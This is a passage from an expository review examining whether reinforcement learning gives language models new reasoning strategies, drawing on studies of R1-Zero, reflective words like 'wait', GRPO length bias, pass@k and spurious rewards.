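But the comparison with people is no reason to trust a trace. Nisbett and Wilson's lesson was that psychologists shouldn't accept people's explanations of their own behaviour without other evidence, and the same caution applies to models. They learned that position affected shoppers' choices by watching what the shoppers chose, rather than from their explanations.

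The shoppers also explained their choice after making it, so a wrong explanation couldn't change which stockings they had picked. But a model writes its trace before its answer and then reads it, so a misleading line can alter the result, as the transplanted traces did in Macar and colleagues' experiment. The further claim that models misreport their reasoning in a humanlike way would need evidence that models and people leave out the same kinds of causes in the same situations, which a hint test on models alone can't provide.

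## What the model did before reinforcement learning

Researchers who credit reinforcement learning with a behaviour also need to measure that behaviour in the base model, using the same problems, prompt, sampling settings and coding scheme. The count of reflective words in *DeepSeek-R1* rose sevenfold, so it must have started above zero, which suggests that this control is needed.

Comparisons of a model before and after reinforcement learning must use the same prompt, because base models are very sensitive to it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of the MATH-500 problems when given the bare question and 0.0% when the question was in R1-Zero's template. A training run that started from the template could therefore raise the score greatly just by recovering the accuracy lost to the template. Sampling settings also matter. Kou and colleagues found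 that the OLMo-3 base model wrote "wait" about 5 times per thousand tokens at either of two temperatures. After reinforcement learning, it wrote the word about 12 times per thousand tokens at the higher temperature and 76.5 times at the lower one. The same training run thus increased the word's frequency by a factor of about 2.5 or 15, depending on the sampling temperature.

### Reflection at "epoch 0"

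Within weeks of R1-Zero's release, Liu, Chen and colleagues searched base models' responses for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again". They sampled eight responses to each of 500 MATH questions at each of ten temperatures. Models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-Math and Rho-Math families all used such phrases, and only the Llama 3 models didn't. The researchers concluded that the aha moment appears at "epoch 0", before any reinforcement learning.

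The researchers also read some of the reflections. Qwen2.5-Math-7B sometimes confirmed a right answer or corrected a wrong one. It also sometimes changed a right answer to a wrong one (in one case from 12 to 4) or reflected repeatedly without reaching an answer, and the researchers called these last two kinds superficial. In a smaller Qwen model, most reflective phrases appeared in wrong responses. This is weak evidence against reflection, because the model gets only about a third of MATH-500 right with the same template, so most of its phrases of any kind appear in wrong responses.

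The February study left out DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, from the same team in March, tested it with R1-Zero's template and another 500 MATH questions. Its responses also included self-reflection. On a question about the first 15 rows of Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first $n$ rows, which simplifies to $n(n+1)/2$. In another response, it wrote "Aha!" and then applied the formula for $\sin 3a$ to $\sin(a+2b)$, where it generally doesn't hold. The base model could therefore produce both useful fresh starts and empty claims of insight, much like those people later noticed in R1-Zero.

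The team's counts are conservative. The team counted a response as reflective only if it contained a listed phrase and GPT-4o-mini also judged it reflective. This removed cases like "increase $k$ and check again", where the phrase is part of a search procedure. But the list leaves out "wait", because base models often write it without reflecting. *From Emergence to Control* (2025), which used a list that includes "wait", found that the word accounted for about 97.2% of the reflections it detected in R1's output. The team's counts therefore show that base models reflect, but they don't reliably measure how much more the trained models reflect.

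R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model. To test whether reflection helped, the researchers took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. If reflection made no difference, one would expect roughly an even split, although the model may also reflect more when it has already made a mistake.

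The five- to sevenfold rise in reflective words that DeepSeek counted is about what longer text alone would produce. R1-Zero's correct responses averaged 4,965 characters, eight times the base model's 621. This comparison is rough, because the word counts and the lengths come from studies that used different problems, and it doesn't account for the late spikes in "wait". But it gives no reason to think that reflective words took up a larger share of the text.

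### Why wrong answers grow longer

Part of the added length comes from the training algorithm. Leaving out the limit on each update, the quantity that GRPO tries to increase is

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}A_i\,\rho_{i,t}$$

where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, $A_i$ is its advantage, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of token $t$ divided by the old one. The factor $1/|o_i|$ spreads the advantage over the whole response, so each token gets $A_i/|o_i|$.

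If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.58, each token gets −0.0058 in a 100-token answer but −0.00058 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages each token of the long answer only a tenth as strongly. Among right answers, training favours the short ones, because each of their tokens gets a stronger push. Over many updates, the model's wrong answers tend to get longer.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes a version of GRPO called Dr. GRPO, which drops this length factor. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that nearly all or nearly none of the responses get right. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with each method, responses got longer under both while the reward was rising, but under ordinary GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward levelled off. Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter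 with no loss of accuracy. The researchers found the same length factor in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm, so replications that used PPO instead of GRPO may have had the same bias.

The bias favours short right answers, so it can't explain why R1-Zero's right answers got much longer. An experiment in the February study helps explain that growth. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and nothing otherwise. For the first 88 steps, the model mostly learned to earn the 0.1 by finishing within the token limit, and its responses got shorter. Then it began to earn the full reward by trying more combinations of numbers, and its responses got longer again. Others had read this pattern of a dip and a sudden rise in length as an aha moment, but the model had been retrying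 since the start of training.

The researchers describe the training as turning superficial self-reflection into effective self-reflection. They claim less than DeepSeek does, but they still credit reinforcement learning with a real improvement. Response length also isn't necessarily a measure of reflection. When they trained a different Qwen model on mathematics, the number of reflective phrases didn't rise and fall with the length of the responses.

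### Corrections during pretraining

If base models can reflect, they must develop the ability during pretraining. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) looked for it in 40 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model family in sizes of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. For each problem in six datasets, the researchers gave the model a worked solution with small errors introduced by another language model, followed by the word "Wait," and let it continue. In a second version, the model had written the faulty solution itself.

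An OLMo-2 model trained on only 198 billion tokens, a small fraction of its eventual total, continued one faulty solution with "we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8." Of 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset, 231 included at least one recovery from a planted error, and 154 included at least one recovery from the model's own error. One recovery is weak evidence when some of the datasets have more than 8,000 items. The researchers also counted every right answer as reflection, even if it never mentioned the error.

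The trend over pretraining is better evidence. When the errors were planted, accuracy rose with the amount of pretraining, and the correlation averaged 0.76 across the datasets. When the errors were the model's own, the correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.69, although models pointed out mistakes more often as pretraining went on. So they learned to point out mistakes before they learned to correct them. The test using the models' own errors was also harder by design, because it kept only the questions that every checkpoint of a given size had failed.

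The researchers varied the added word as well. Without it, later checkpoints still recovered from some errors, usually without comment. With "Wait, I made a mistake", accuracy was much higher. Plain "Wait," fell in between, and the results fit a simple mixture:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{Wait}}=e\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{told}}+(1-e)\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{silent}}$$

Here $e$ is the share of responses in which the model acknowledged an error after "Wait,". When it did, it performed about as well as when the prompt had told it about the mistake. Otherwise, it performed about as well as with no prompt. More pretraining raised $e$.

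But in most of these tests, the researchers supplied the word "Wait". A model might be able to continue sensibly after "Wait" but never write the word itself, and reinforcement learning can only reward what the model writes on its own. In Kou and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model wrote "wait" 0.16 times per thousand tokens. The instruction-tuned models built from it, including one trained with RLVR, didn't write it at all.

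### Two models and one game

None of this proves that the base model's behaviour affects what reinforcement learning can achieve. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested that in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* by changing the base model. They first compared Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which are about the same size and were about equally bad at Countdown before training. After 250 steps of identical training, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

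A typical problem is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in the models' attempts:

- verification, or checking a result ("Let's verify this result by...")
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or aiming for an intermediate result first
- backward chaining, or starting from the target and asking what would produce it

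Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama, and more often than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which rarely backtracked. Around step 30 of training, Qwen's accuracy and response length rose sharply, and its gains coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking. Later in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks like "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until something worked. A count of verification statements would have fallen then, even though the model was still testing candidates against the target.

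The researchers then gave Llama the behaviours it lacked. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to Countdown problems using particular behaviours, such as backtracking alone or all four together, and fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of these solutions before reinforcement learning. Llama then improved as much as Qwen or more. It improved just as much when every example ended in a wrong answer. It stayed at about 30% to 35% when the examples contained an empty reasoning section, or one filled with placeholder tokens to the same length. Fine-tuning on empty reasoning also hurt Qwen, which stopped using the behaviours it had started with.

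This is much stronger evidence than the original comparison, because Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, while the versions of Llama differed only in 1,000 examples. What the model does before reinforcement learning evidently affects how much it gains. It also makes sense that the wrong examples worked, because a failed attempt at Countdown can still show how to search, by trying a combination, comparing it with the target and moving on.

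It is less clear that the four named behaviours made the difference. The control examples contained no reasoning, so the primed models had also seen a thousand pages of arithmetic on Countdown problems that the control models hadn't. A better control would have been direct solutions of the same length, without checking or backtracking.

The last experiment comes closer to that. Gandhi and colleagues sorted documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, by whether they contained the four behaviours. They had a Qwen model rewrite both groups as questions, thoughts and answers, then continued pretraining two copies of Llama, each on 8.3 million tokens from one group. After reinforcement learning, the copy trained on the behaviour-rich pages matched Qwen, while the other improved only a little. Both copies had trained on mathematics in the same format, rewritten by the same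 model. However, the researchers told the rewriting model to make sure the behaviours appeared in the first group, so it may have added some that the web pages lacked.

When Llama had learned all four behaviours before reinforcement learning, the training increased backtracking and verification and reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. But when Llama had learned only backtracking and one of those last two, that other behaviour persisted. Reinforcement learning therefore kept the behaviours that helped on Countdown, given what else the model could do. On a task that rewards planning more than search, it might well have kept a different pair.

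The study doesn't establish that a base model must have these behaviours, though the researchers lean towards that view. Ordinary Llama failed to develop them in 250 steps, with four attempts per problem and at most 1,024 tokens per attempt, but a longer run might have succeeded. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) later reported a similar failure in models that reasoned poorly in Korean. Training with GRPO didn't improve their reasoning in Korean, and tests with wrong solutions to mathematics problems showed that they hadn't learned to correct themselves in the language either. Neither failure shows that a different training run couldn't succeed.

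### Where "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues tracked how often open models wrote the word "wait" over the course of their training. They treated the word as absent if a model wrote it less than once per 20,000 tokens.

The researchers found 18 zero-RL runs that started from Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral base models that didn't write "wait". They included only runs they could evaluate reliably. In 17 of the 18, the word was still absent after training, though accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by a median of 42.9 percentage points. Some of that gain reflects the base models' trouble with an unfamiliar template, but the trained models were good at mathematics. No other phrase replaced "wait". In the researchers' own runs on Qwen2.5-Math, "hmm" and "hold on" were just as rare, and nearly every sentence that opened with a word from their list opened with "however".

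| Model | Stage of training | MATH-500, before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 10.8%, 91.4% | 0, below 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Zero-RL | 16.9%, 76.0% | below 0.01, 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Zero-RL | 71.2%, 79.0% | below 0.01, 0.29 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Trace fine-tuning | 35.8%, 89.5% | below 0.01, 3.25 |
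| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1%, 35.7% | 0.04, 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Zero-RL | 52.3%, 84.9% | 5.07, 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B | Zero-RL | 65.8%, 76.4% | 4.95, 6.62 |

Most models that write "wait" learned to do so from text. Of 14 models that did not use the word at first and were then trained on reasoning traces, 13 began using it. In OLMo-3, its frequency rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens during mid-training, when the developers added reasoning traces to the data. Because they changed other things at the same time, the rise can be traced to that stage of training but not to particular documents. A panel of annotators judged that "wait" signaled reflection in 15 of 27 uses from the mid-training stage, compared with 2 of 27 from before it.

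When the base model already used the word "wait", the effect of reinforcement learning on how often it appeared depended on the training recipe. In the OLMo-3 developers' run, the rate rose to a peak of 17.0 per thousand tokens before falling back. Kou and colleagues trained the same base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, without the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. The rate fell to 0.81 times its starting level, whereas at the same point in the developers' run it had risen to 1.58 times.

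In another experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait," and the model then wrote the word 7.52 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning with their recipe, it didn't write the word once in three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word also disappeared when the researchers raised the length limit from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens and counted only finished responses, which suggests that training wasn't simply removing long responses. That was a possible explanation because nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had reached the original limit.

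GRPO could in principle let useless phrases spread, but here it removed a word that had been artificially added to open sentences and probably served no purpose. When the researchers repeated the experiment with "Next," as the opener, training removed most of those too, leaving 12%.

### Does "wait" signal an error?

A word's function can change while the word stays in use, so Kou and colleagues tested whether OLMo-3 used "wait" in response to errors. They took correct partial solutions, made a copy of each with one arithmetic error, and had the model continue both versions. They then recorded whether "wait" appeared within two sentences. If the word were unrelated to the error, it would be equally common after both versions.

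They analysed the results with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well someone can tell a signal from noise and how readily they report one. The hit rate $H$ is how often "wait" follows an error, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is how often it follows a correct step. The function $z$ converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

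$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

A higher $d'$ means the word separates errors from correct steps better. A lower criterion $c$ means the model writes the word more readily, whether or not the step is correct.

| OLMo-3 | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after a correct step | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After zero-RL | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

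For the base model, $z(0.471)$ is about −0.07 and $z(0.199)$ is about −0.85, so $d'$ is roughly 0.77. Reinforcement learning raised the hit rate much more than the false-alarm rate. The researchers had predicted that the word would instead lose its connection with errors as it became more common.

Although OLMo-3 already wrote "wait" before reinforcement learning, training appears to have made its use of the word more discriminating. This is better evidence that reinforcement learning affected reasoning than the rise in frequency is, since a model could write "wait" more often for no reason. However, the evidence comes from one training run and from errors that the researchers planted. $d'$ changed much less when OLMo-3's developers applied reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on traces.

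Even after zero-RL, most uses of "wait" may follow correct steps. If one step in ten contains an error, the rates in the table imply that about 24% of the trained model's uses come after an error, up from 21% for the base model. One of the printed examples, "Wait, 2 is 2/1", comes from a solution in which the trained model used the word 36 times. The base model used it 10 times on the same problem, in a response about four-fifths as long. Both models got the answer right.

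The 17 runs show that reinforcement learning rarely produces "wait", the word people most often cite as a sign of self-correction. Kou and colleagues warn that they measured only the word, so the runs don't show that reinforcement learning failed to produce the behaviour. The largest model in those runs had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than R1-Zero. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports emergent reasoning from zero-RL on a model with a trillion parameters, but Kou and colleagues point out that the paper doesn't give how often the base model wrote "wait".

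### When zero doesn't mean never

General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, is the exception among the 18 runs. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per thousand tokens, mostly in real self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." The word stayed below the threshold in a larger Qwen3 model trained with the same recipe, and in the same 4B base model trained with Kou and colleagues' recipe. Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was latent in the base model, because the last stages of Qwen3's pretraining included more reasoning and synthetic text, but they couldn't confirm it.

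This case looks like reinforcement learning producing a habit from almost nothing. How much "almost nothing" amounts to depends on the number of samples. Suppose a behaviour occurs in a fraction $p$ of a model's responses and someone reads $n$ independent responses. The chance of seeing no case is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$. This falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3, so seeing no cases in $n$ responses is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any rate up to about

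$$p=\frac{3}{n}$$

A researcher might sample eight responses to each of 500 problems from a base model and find no backtracking in the 4,000 responses. The true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,300. If it were 1 in 10,000, the test would miss the behaviour about two-thirds of the time. But a training run that samples 500,000 responses would contain about 50 cases, and R1-Zero's run, with over five million responses, would contain more than 500. Training would make backtracking a little more likely each time it helped the model reach a right answer. The rate would have to double only about twelve times to rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2. On a graph that began near zero, the behaviour would look new even though the base model already produced it occasionally.

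To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, the researcher would need about 30,000 responses with no cases. This assumes the responses are independent, which they aren't if the behaviour occurs only on certain problems. Thirty thousand responses to the problems used in training would be far more informative than sixty responses to each of 500 easier ones. The researcher also has to be able to recognise the behaviour. The February study found no reflective phrases in Llama 3.1, but the same team's March paper reports that Llama models frequently write "think again".

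The bound applies to tokens too. The base model behind Open-Reasoner-Zero never wrote "wait" in 424,454 tokens, so its true rate could be as high as 0.007 per thousand tokens. At that rate, 500 million tokens of training responses would contain about 3,500 uses. At the rate seen in General-Reasoner's base model, they would contain over 1,100, which is more than enough for training to reinforce.

A behaviour that is rare in the base model won't necessarily become more common with reinforcement learning. The base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B rarely wrote "wait", and after 400 steps of reinforcement learning the word didn't appear once in 967,101 tokens. A rare behaviour spreads only if the responses containing it earn more reward than the others written for the same problem. An increase from a very low rate is therefore still an effect of reinforcement learning, even if the behaviour itself came from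 the base model. Such an increase doesn't show whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model couldn't solve in any number of attempts.

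## What reinforcement learning adds

The claim that reinforcement learning produced a strategy could mean four things. Suppose a trained model checks its solution to an equation by substituting it back into the original. Training might have created this habit from nothing, or combined it from simpler steps that the base model only took separately, such as putting a number into an expression and comparing two values. It might also have strengthened an existing habit, or taught the model when the habit is useful, for example on equations with square roots, where squaring both sides can introduce false solutions.

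| What training did | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Created the strategy | Shows neither the strategy nor its component steps, in a sample large enough to catch rare cases | Uses the strategy |
| Combined it from parts | Takes the component steps, but never together | Takes them together, including on unfamiliar problems |
| Made it more frequent | Uses the whole strategy occasionally | Uses it more often, whether or not it helps |
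| Taught when to use it | Uses the whole strategy with little regard to the problem | Uses it more where it helps and less where it doesn't |

The total number of times a model uses a strategy across a test set can't show whether reinforcement learning made the model use that strategy more in general or only taught it when the strategy helps. A model that learns to check its work only where checking helps will also check more often overall if checking helps on most of the problems. Researchers need separate rates for problems where the strategy helps and problems where it doesn't.

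Creation is the hardest to establish, because samples can only put an upper limit on how common a behaviour was in the base model. It is also hard to distinguish from combination, since every solution consists of tokens the base model can write. Researchers therefore have to specify in advance what counts as a part.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Most of the debate has been about a related question, which is whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model can't. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If a model writes $n$ responses and $c$ of them are correct, the usual estimate is

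$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The ratio is the share of possible sets of $k$ responses that contain no correct response. With 10 responses, 2 of them correct, and $k=3$, there are 120 possible sets, and 56 contain only wrong answers. So pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Researchers then average pass@$k$ over all problems.

A trained model can outscore its base model with one attempt per problem ($k=1$) but score lower when $k$ is large. Suppose the base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, while the trained model solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 6%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only A, so it scores 50%.

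Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models (7 to 32 billion parameters) with versions that other teams had trained by zero-RL. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but on every mathematics benchmark the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, rose into the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$. When the researchers trained a model themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. By contrast, a model distilled from R1 stayed well above its base model at every $k$. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but doesn't give them new ways to reason.

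Luck could account for some of the base models' late successes. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would solve about 64% of the problems at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 (leaving out one unclear case) and 4 of 6. The base models also caught up on programming tasks, where guesses are very unlikely to pass all the tests. Luck probably inflates the AIME curves somewhat, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason the base models catch up.

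Their other argument is weaker. On two AIME problems, they found that the base model gave the trained model's responses low perplexity, meaning that it predicted their tokens well. They inferred that the base model was likely to write such responses itself. But perplexity is an average over tokens, so a few improbable tokens barely change it. Suppose a 1,000-token response contains ten tokens that are each 100 times less probable under the base model than under the trained one, and the two models agree on the rest. The base model's perplexity is then less than 5% higher, but the base model is $10^{20}$ times less likely to write that response.

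Two models can also solve the same problems with different strategies. If the base model solves an equation once in 256 attempts by trying numbers, and the trained model solves it every time by factoring, both get the same pass@256 score on that equation. Pass@256 measures only whether a model can reach a correct answer, so researchers have to read the solutions to identify the strategy.

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that longer training would have changed the result. Liu, Diao and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling, a claim that Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe cite in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). Yue and colleagues left this possibility open. One of the coding models they tested had trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400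 for R1-Zero. The two findings don't contradict each other, because reinforcement learning may narrow the range of problems a model can solve in a short run but widen it in a much longer one.

### Gains without a useful reward

Accuracy can rise during RLVR even if the reward carries no information about which answers are right. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2025, when models such as Qwen2.5-Math improved substantially with random or incorrect rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three such schemes. One rewards each response at random, with a probability of one half in that paper's experiments. Another rewards only wrong answers. The third rewards responses that match an incorrect answer the model gives most often.

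Researchers disagree about what causes the gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* attributes them to training that makes the model more likely to recall memorised answers to test questions it has already seen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data believed to be new to Qwen2.5-Math. It reports that random rewards, combined with the limit on the size of each update, mainly change the model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Lower entropy can raise accuracy by itself. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives various wrong answers otherwise, always choosing its most common answer raises its accuracy on that question to 100% without teaching it anything.

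A rise in both accuracy and reflection doesn't show that the reward favoured reflection. An otherwise identical training run with random rewards would show how much of each increase comes from the training procedure alone.

Even with a genuine reward, reinforcement learning can mostly change how a model presents its answers. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with GRPO. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when answers had to be in the required format, but changed much less when format was ignored. Training had strengthened internal features mostly to do with layout and arithmetic symbols, and artificially strengthening the same features in the base model reproduced the gain in formatted answers. Over another 2,000 steps of training, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so there was some improvement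 in reasoning, but it came after most of the change in formatting.

### Learning when to reason

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether training mainly teaches models when to reason. They compared nine reasoning models with their base models. Four were zero-RL models from the Open-Reasoner-Zero series, four were distilled from R1, and QwQ-32B had gone through both kinds of training.

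For each reasoning model, the researchers grouped the sentences in its traces by the model's internal activity, which gave 5 to 15 categories of reasoning step. For each category, they found a direction that made the base model write that kind of step when added to its activations. They then had the base model solve problems while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's activity to choose a category and added the matching direction to the base model's activations.

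The pushes closed 76% of the accuracy gap for the zero-RL models on average, but only 11% for the distilled ones. In the zero-RL pairs, they affected only about 5% to 12% of tokens. When the researchers chose the category at random in two of these pairs, the share of the gap closed fell to between 20% and 28%. With pushes in random directions, the base model did worse than with none. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

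The averages combine different results for smaller and larger models. On the two sets of MATH problems, the method closed about 93% of the gap for the zero-RL models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but only about 52% for those with 7 and 32 billion. Timing of this kind therefore leaves about half of the larger models' gain on MATH unexplained.

The experiment also doesn't separate "when" from "how" as cleanly as the title suggests. The researchers fitted the directions, and the strength of each push, to the tokens that the reasoning model would have written. The directions may therefore contain some of what the reasoning model learned in training. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure for the distilled models could reflect a failure to find good directions.

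### One token in twenty-five

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each. Accuracy rose from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then tried to reproduce this gain by changing single tokens in the base model's output, without changing the model itself.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave both models the text so far and compared their most probable next tokens. If the tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's token. Otherwise, they sampled from the base model as usual. The most probable tokens differed at about 4% of positions.

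| Change to the base model's writing | Accuracy | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00% | |
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| Begin with "Alright", then use the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% |
| Use the trained model's top token at disagreements | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.48% | none |

The 90.5% is less surprising than it sounds, because at the other 96% of positions the two models have the same top token by definition. If the base model had always written that token, the combined text would have been exactly what the trained model writes when it always picks its top token. The experiment shows that letting the base model sample at those positions does little harm.

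The smaller interventions are more informative. Every response in the main experiment began with "Alright", because the trained model nearly always opens that way. Starting with that word and letting the base model write the rest produced about a third of the gain. The word probably puts the model into a style of text that tends to contain careful working, and it is hard to see it as a reasoning strategy. The trained model's later choices added another 5.2 percentage points. Most of that depended on which token it chose, since choosing the base model's own most likely token where the two models disagreed added only 1.5 points.

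Those later choices involved more than extra reflection. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times, so Zhang and colleagues tried inserting the word by rule. One rule added it whenever the base model began a new section straight after a formula, and accuracy fell by more than half. Another added it whenever "Wait" was among the base model's five most probable next tokens. Accuracy fell to 6.25%, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. The word evidently helps only in the right places, if at all, though these rules were crude and a better one might do more. The researchers suggest keeping only the trained model's reflective words, in their original positions, and comparing the result with a rule that inserts them equally often.

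The 4% could still reflect a substantial change in the model's strategy. Responses in the main experiment averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 tokens, and each one becomes part of the input for everything that follows. In one response, after the model had added 404 and 405 to get 809, the trained model's token was "Wait", and a check for double-counted cases followed. At points like this, the base model's top token was often "So", "But" or the start of a new heading. The base model wrote most of the words in the check but probably would not have started it. The borrowed tokens also nearly doubled the length of the base model's responses.

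The number of replaced tokens is a poor guide to how much the strategy changed, because not every replacement is a decision. In 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording and another 12% were mathematical formatting. Only 2.6% were opening words, pauses or the prefix "Re-".

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training only makes the base model's most likely responses even more likely. They used a method that in effect raises each response's probability to the fourth power and rescales the results, so a response three times as probable as another becomes 81 times as probable. This recovered only 18% of the gain on MATH-500 and gave no consistent improvement on AIME. Reinforcement learning favours responses that earn rewards, which are not always the ones the base model was already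 most likely to give. However, the fourth-power method also left more AIME responses without a final answer, so it may have failed there partly because it is hard to apply to long responses.

With 256 attempts per problem (pass@256), the base model and the trained model solved almost the same share, 61.6% and 61.4%, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The combination of the two solved 67.5%, a lead that could be due to chance over the base model but probably isn't over the trained model. Apparently, the trained model's good choices can be useful without the loss of variety that came with them, so a flat or falling pass@256 doesn't mean that training taught the model nothing.

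### When the starting repertoire is known

Nobody knows exactly which strategies Qwen or DeepSeek-V3 learned in pretraining. Researchers can avoid this problem by using small artificial tasks, where they decide what the model learns before reinforcement learning.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe pretrained a small model from scratch on a made-up language with 20 symbols and rules for replacing strings. For example, "ae" might become "c", and "bc" might become "a". The pretraining text applied one rule at a time, so "bae" became "bc" and then "a". The researchers then used GRPO to train the model to reduce long strings to a single symbol within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time would exceed that limit, so the model needed shortcuts such as going from "bae" straight to "a".

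On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. Valid shortcuts became common after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single steps at around 12,500. Invalid shortcuts stayed rare, even though the reward covered only the format and the final symbol. An invalid shortcut that ended on the right symbol received the same reward as a valid one.

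The researchers explain this by the way GRPO compares responses within a group. Suppose $n$ of $G$ responses are correct, and some habit appears in $k^+$ of the correct responses and $k^-$ of the wrong ones. Adding up the advantages of the responses with the habit gives a net push proportional to

$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

GRPO credits every token in a correct response and penalizes every token in a wrong one, so a habit that makes no difference should get no consistent push over many groups of responses. Suppose four of eight responses are correct. If a useless "wait" appears in three correct responses and three wrong ones, the net push is 3/4 − 3/4 = 0. A valid shortcut that appears in three correct responses and one wrong one gets 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, and becomes more common.

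The researchers repeatedly fine-tuned a comparison model on its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first but levelled off, and it wrote many more invalid shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute this to its never learning from failures, but that can't fully explain the difference. If a habit is more common in failures than in successes, copying only the successes should also reduce it on average. The difference may be due more to noise or to how the fine-tuning reused its data.

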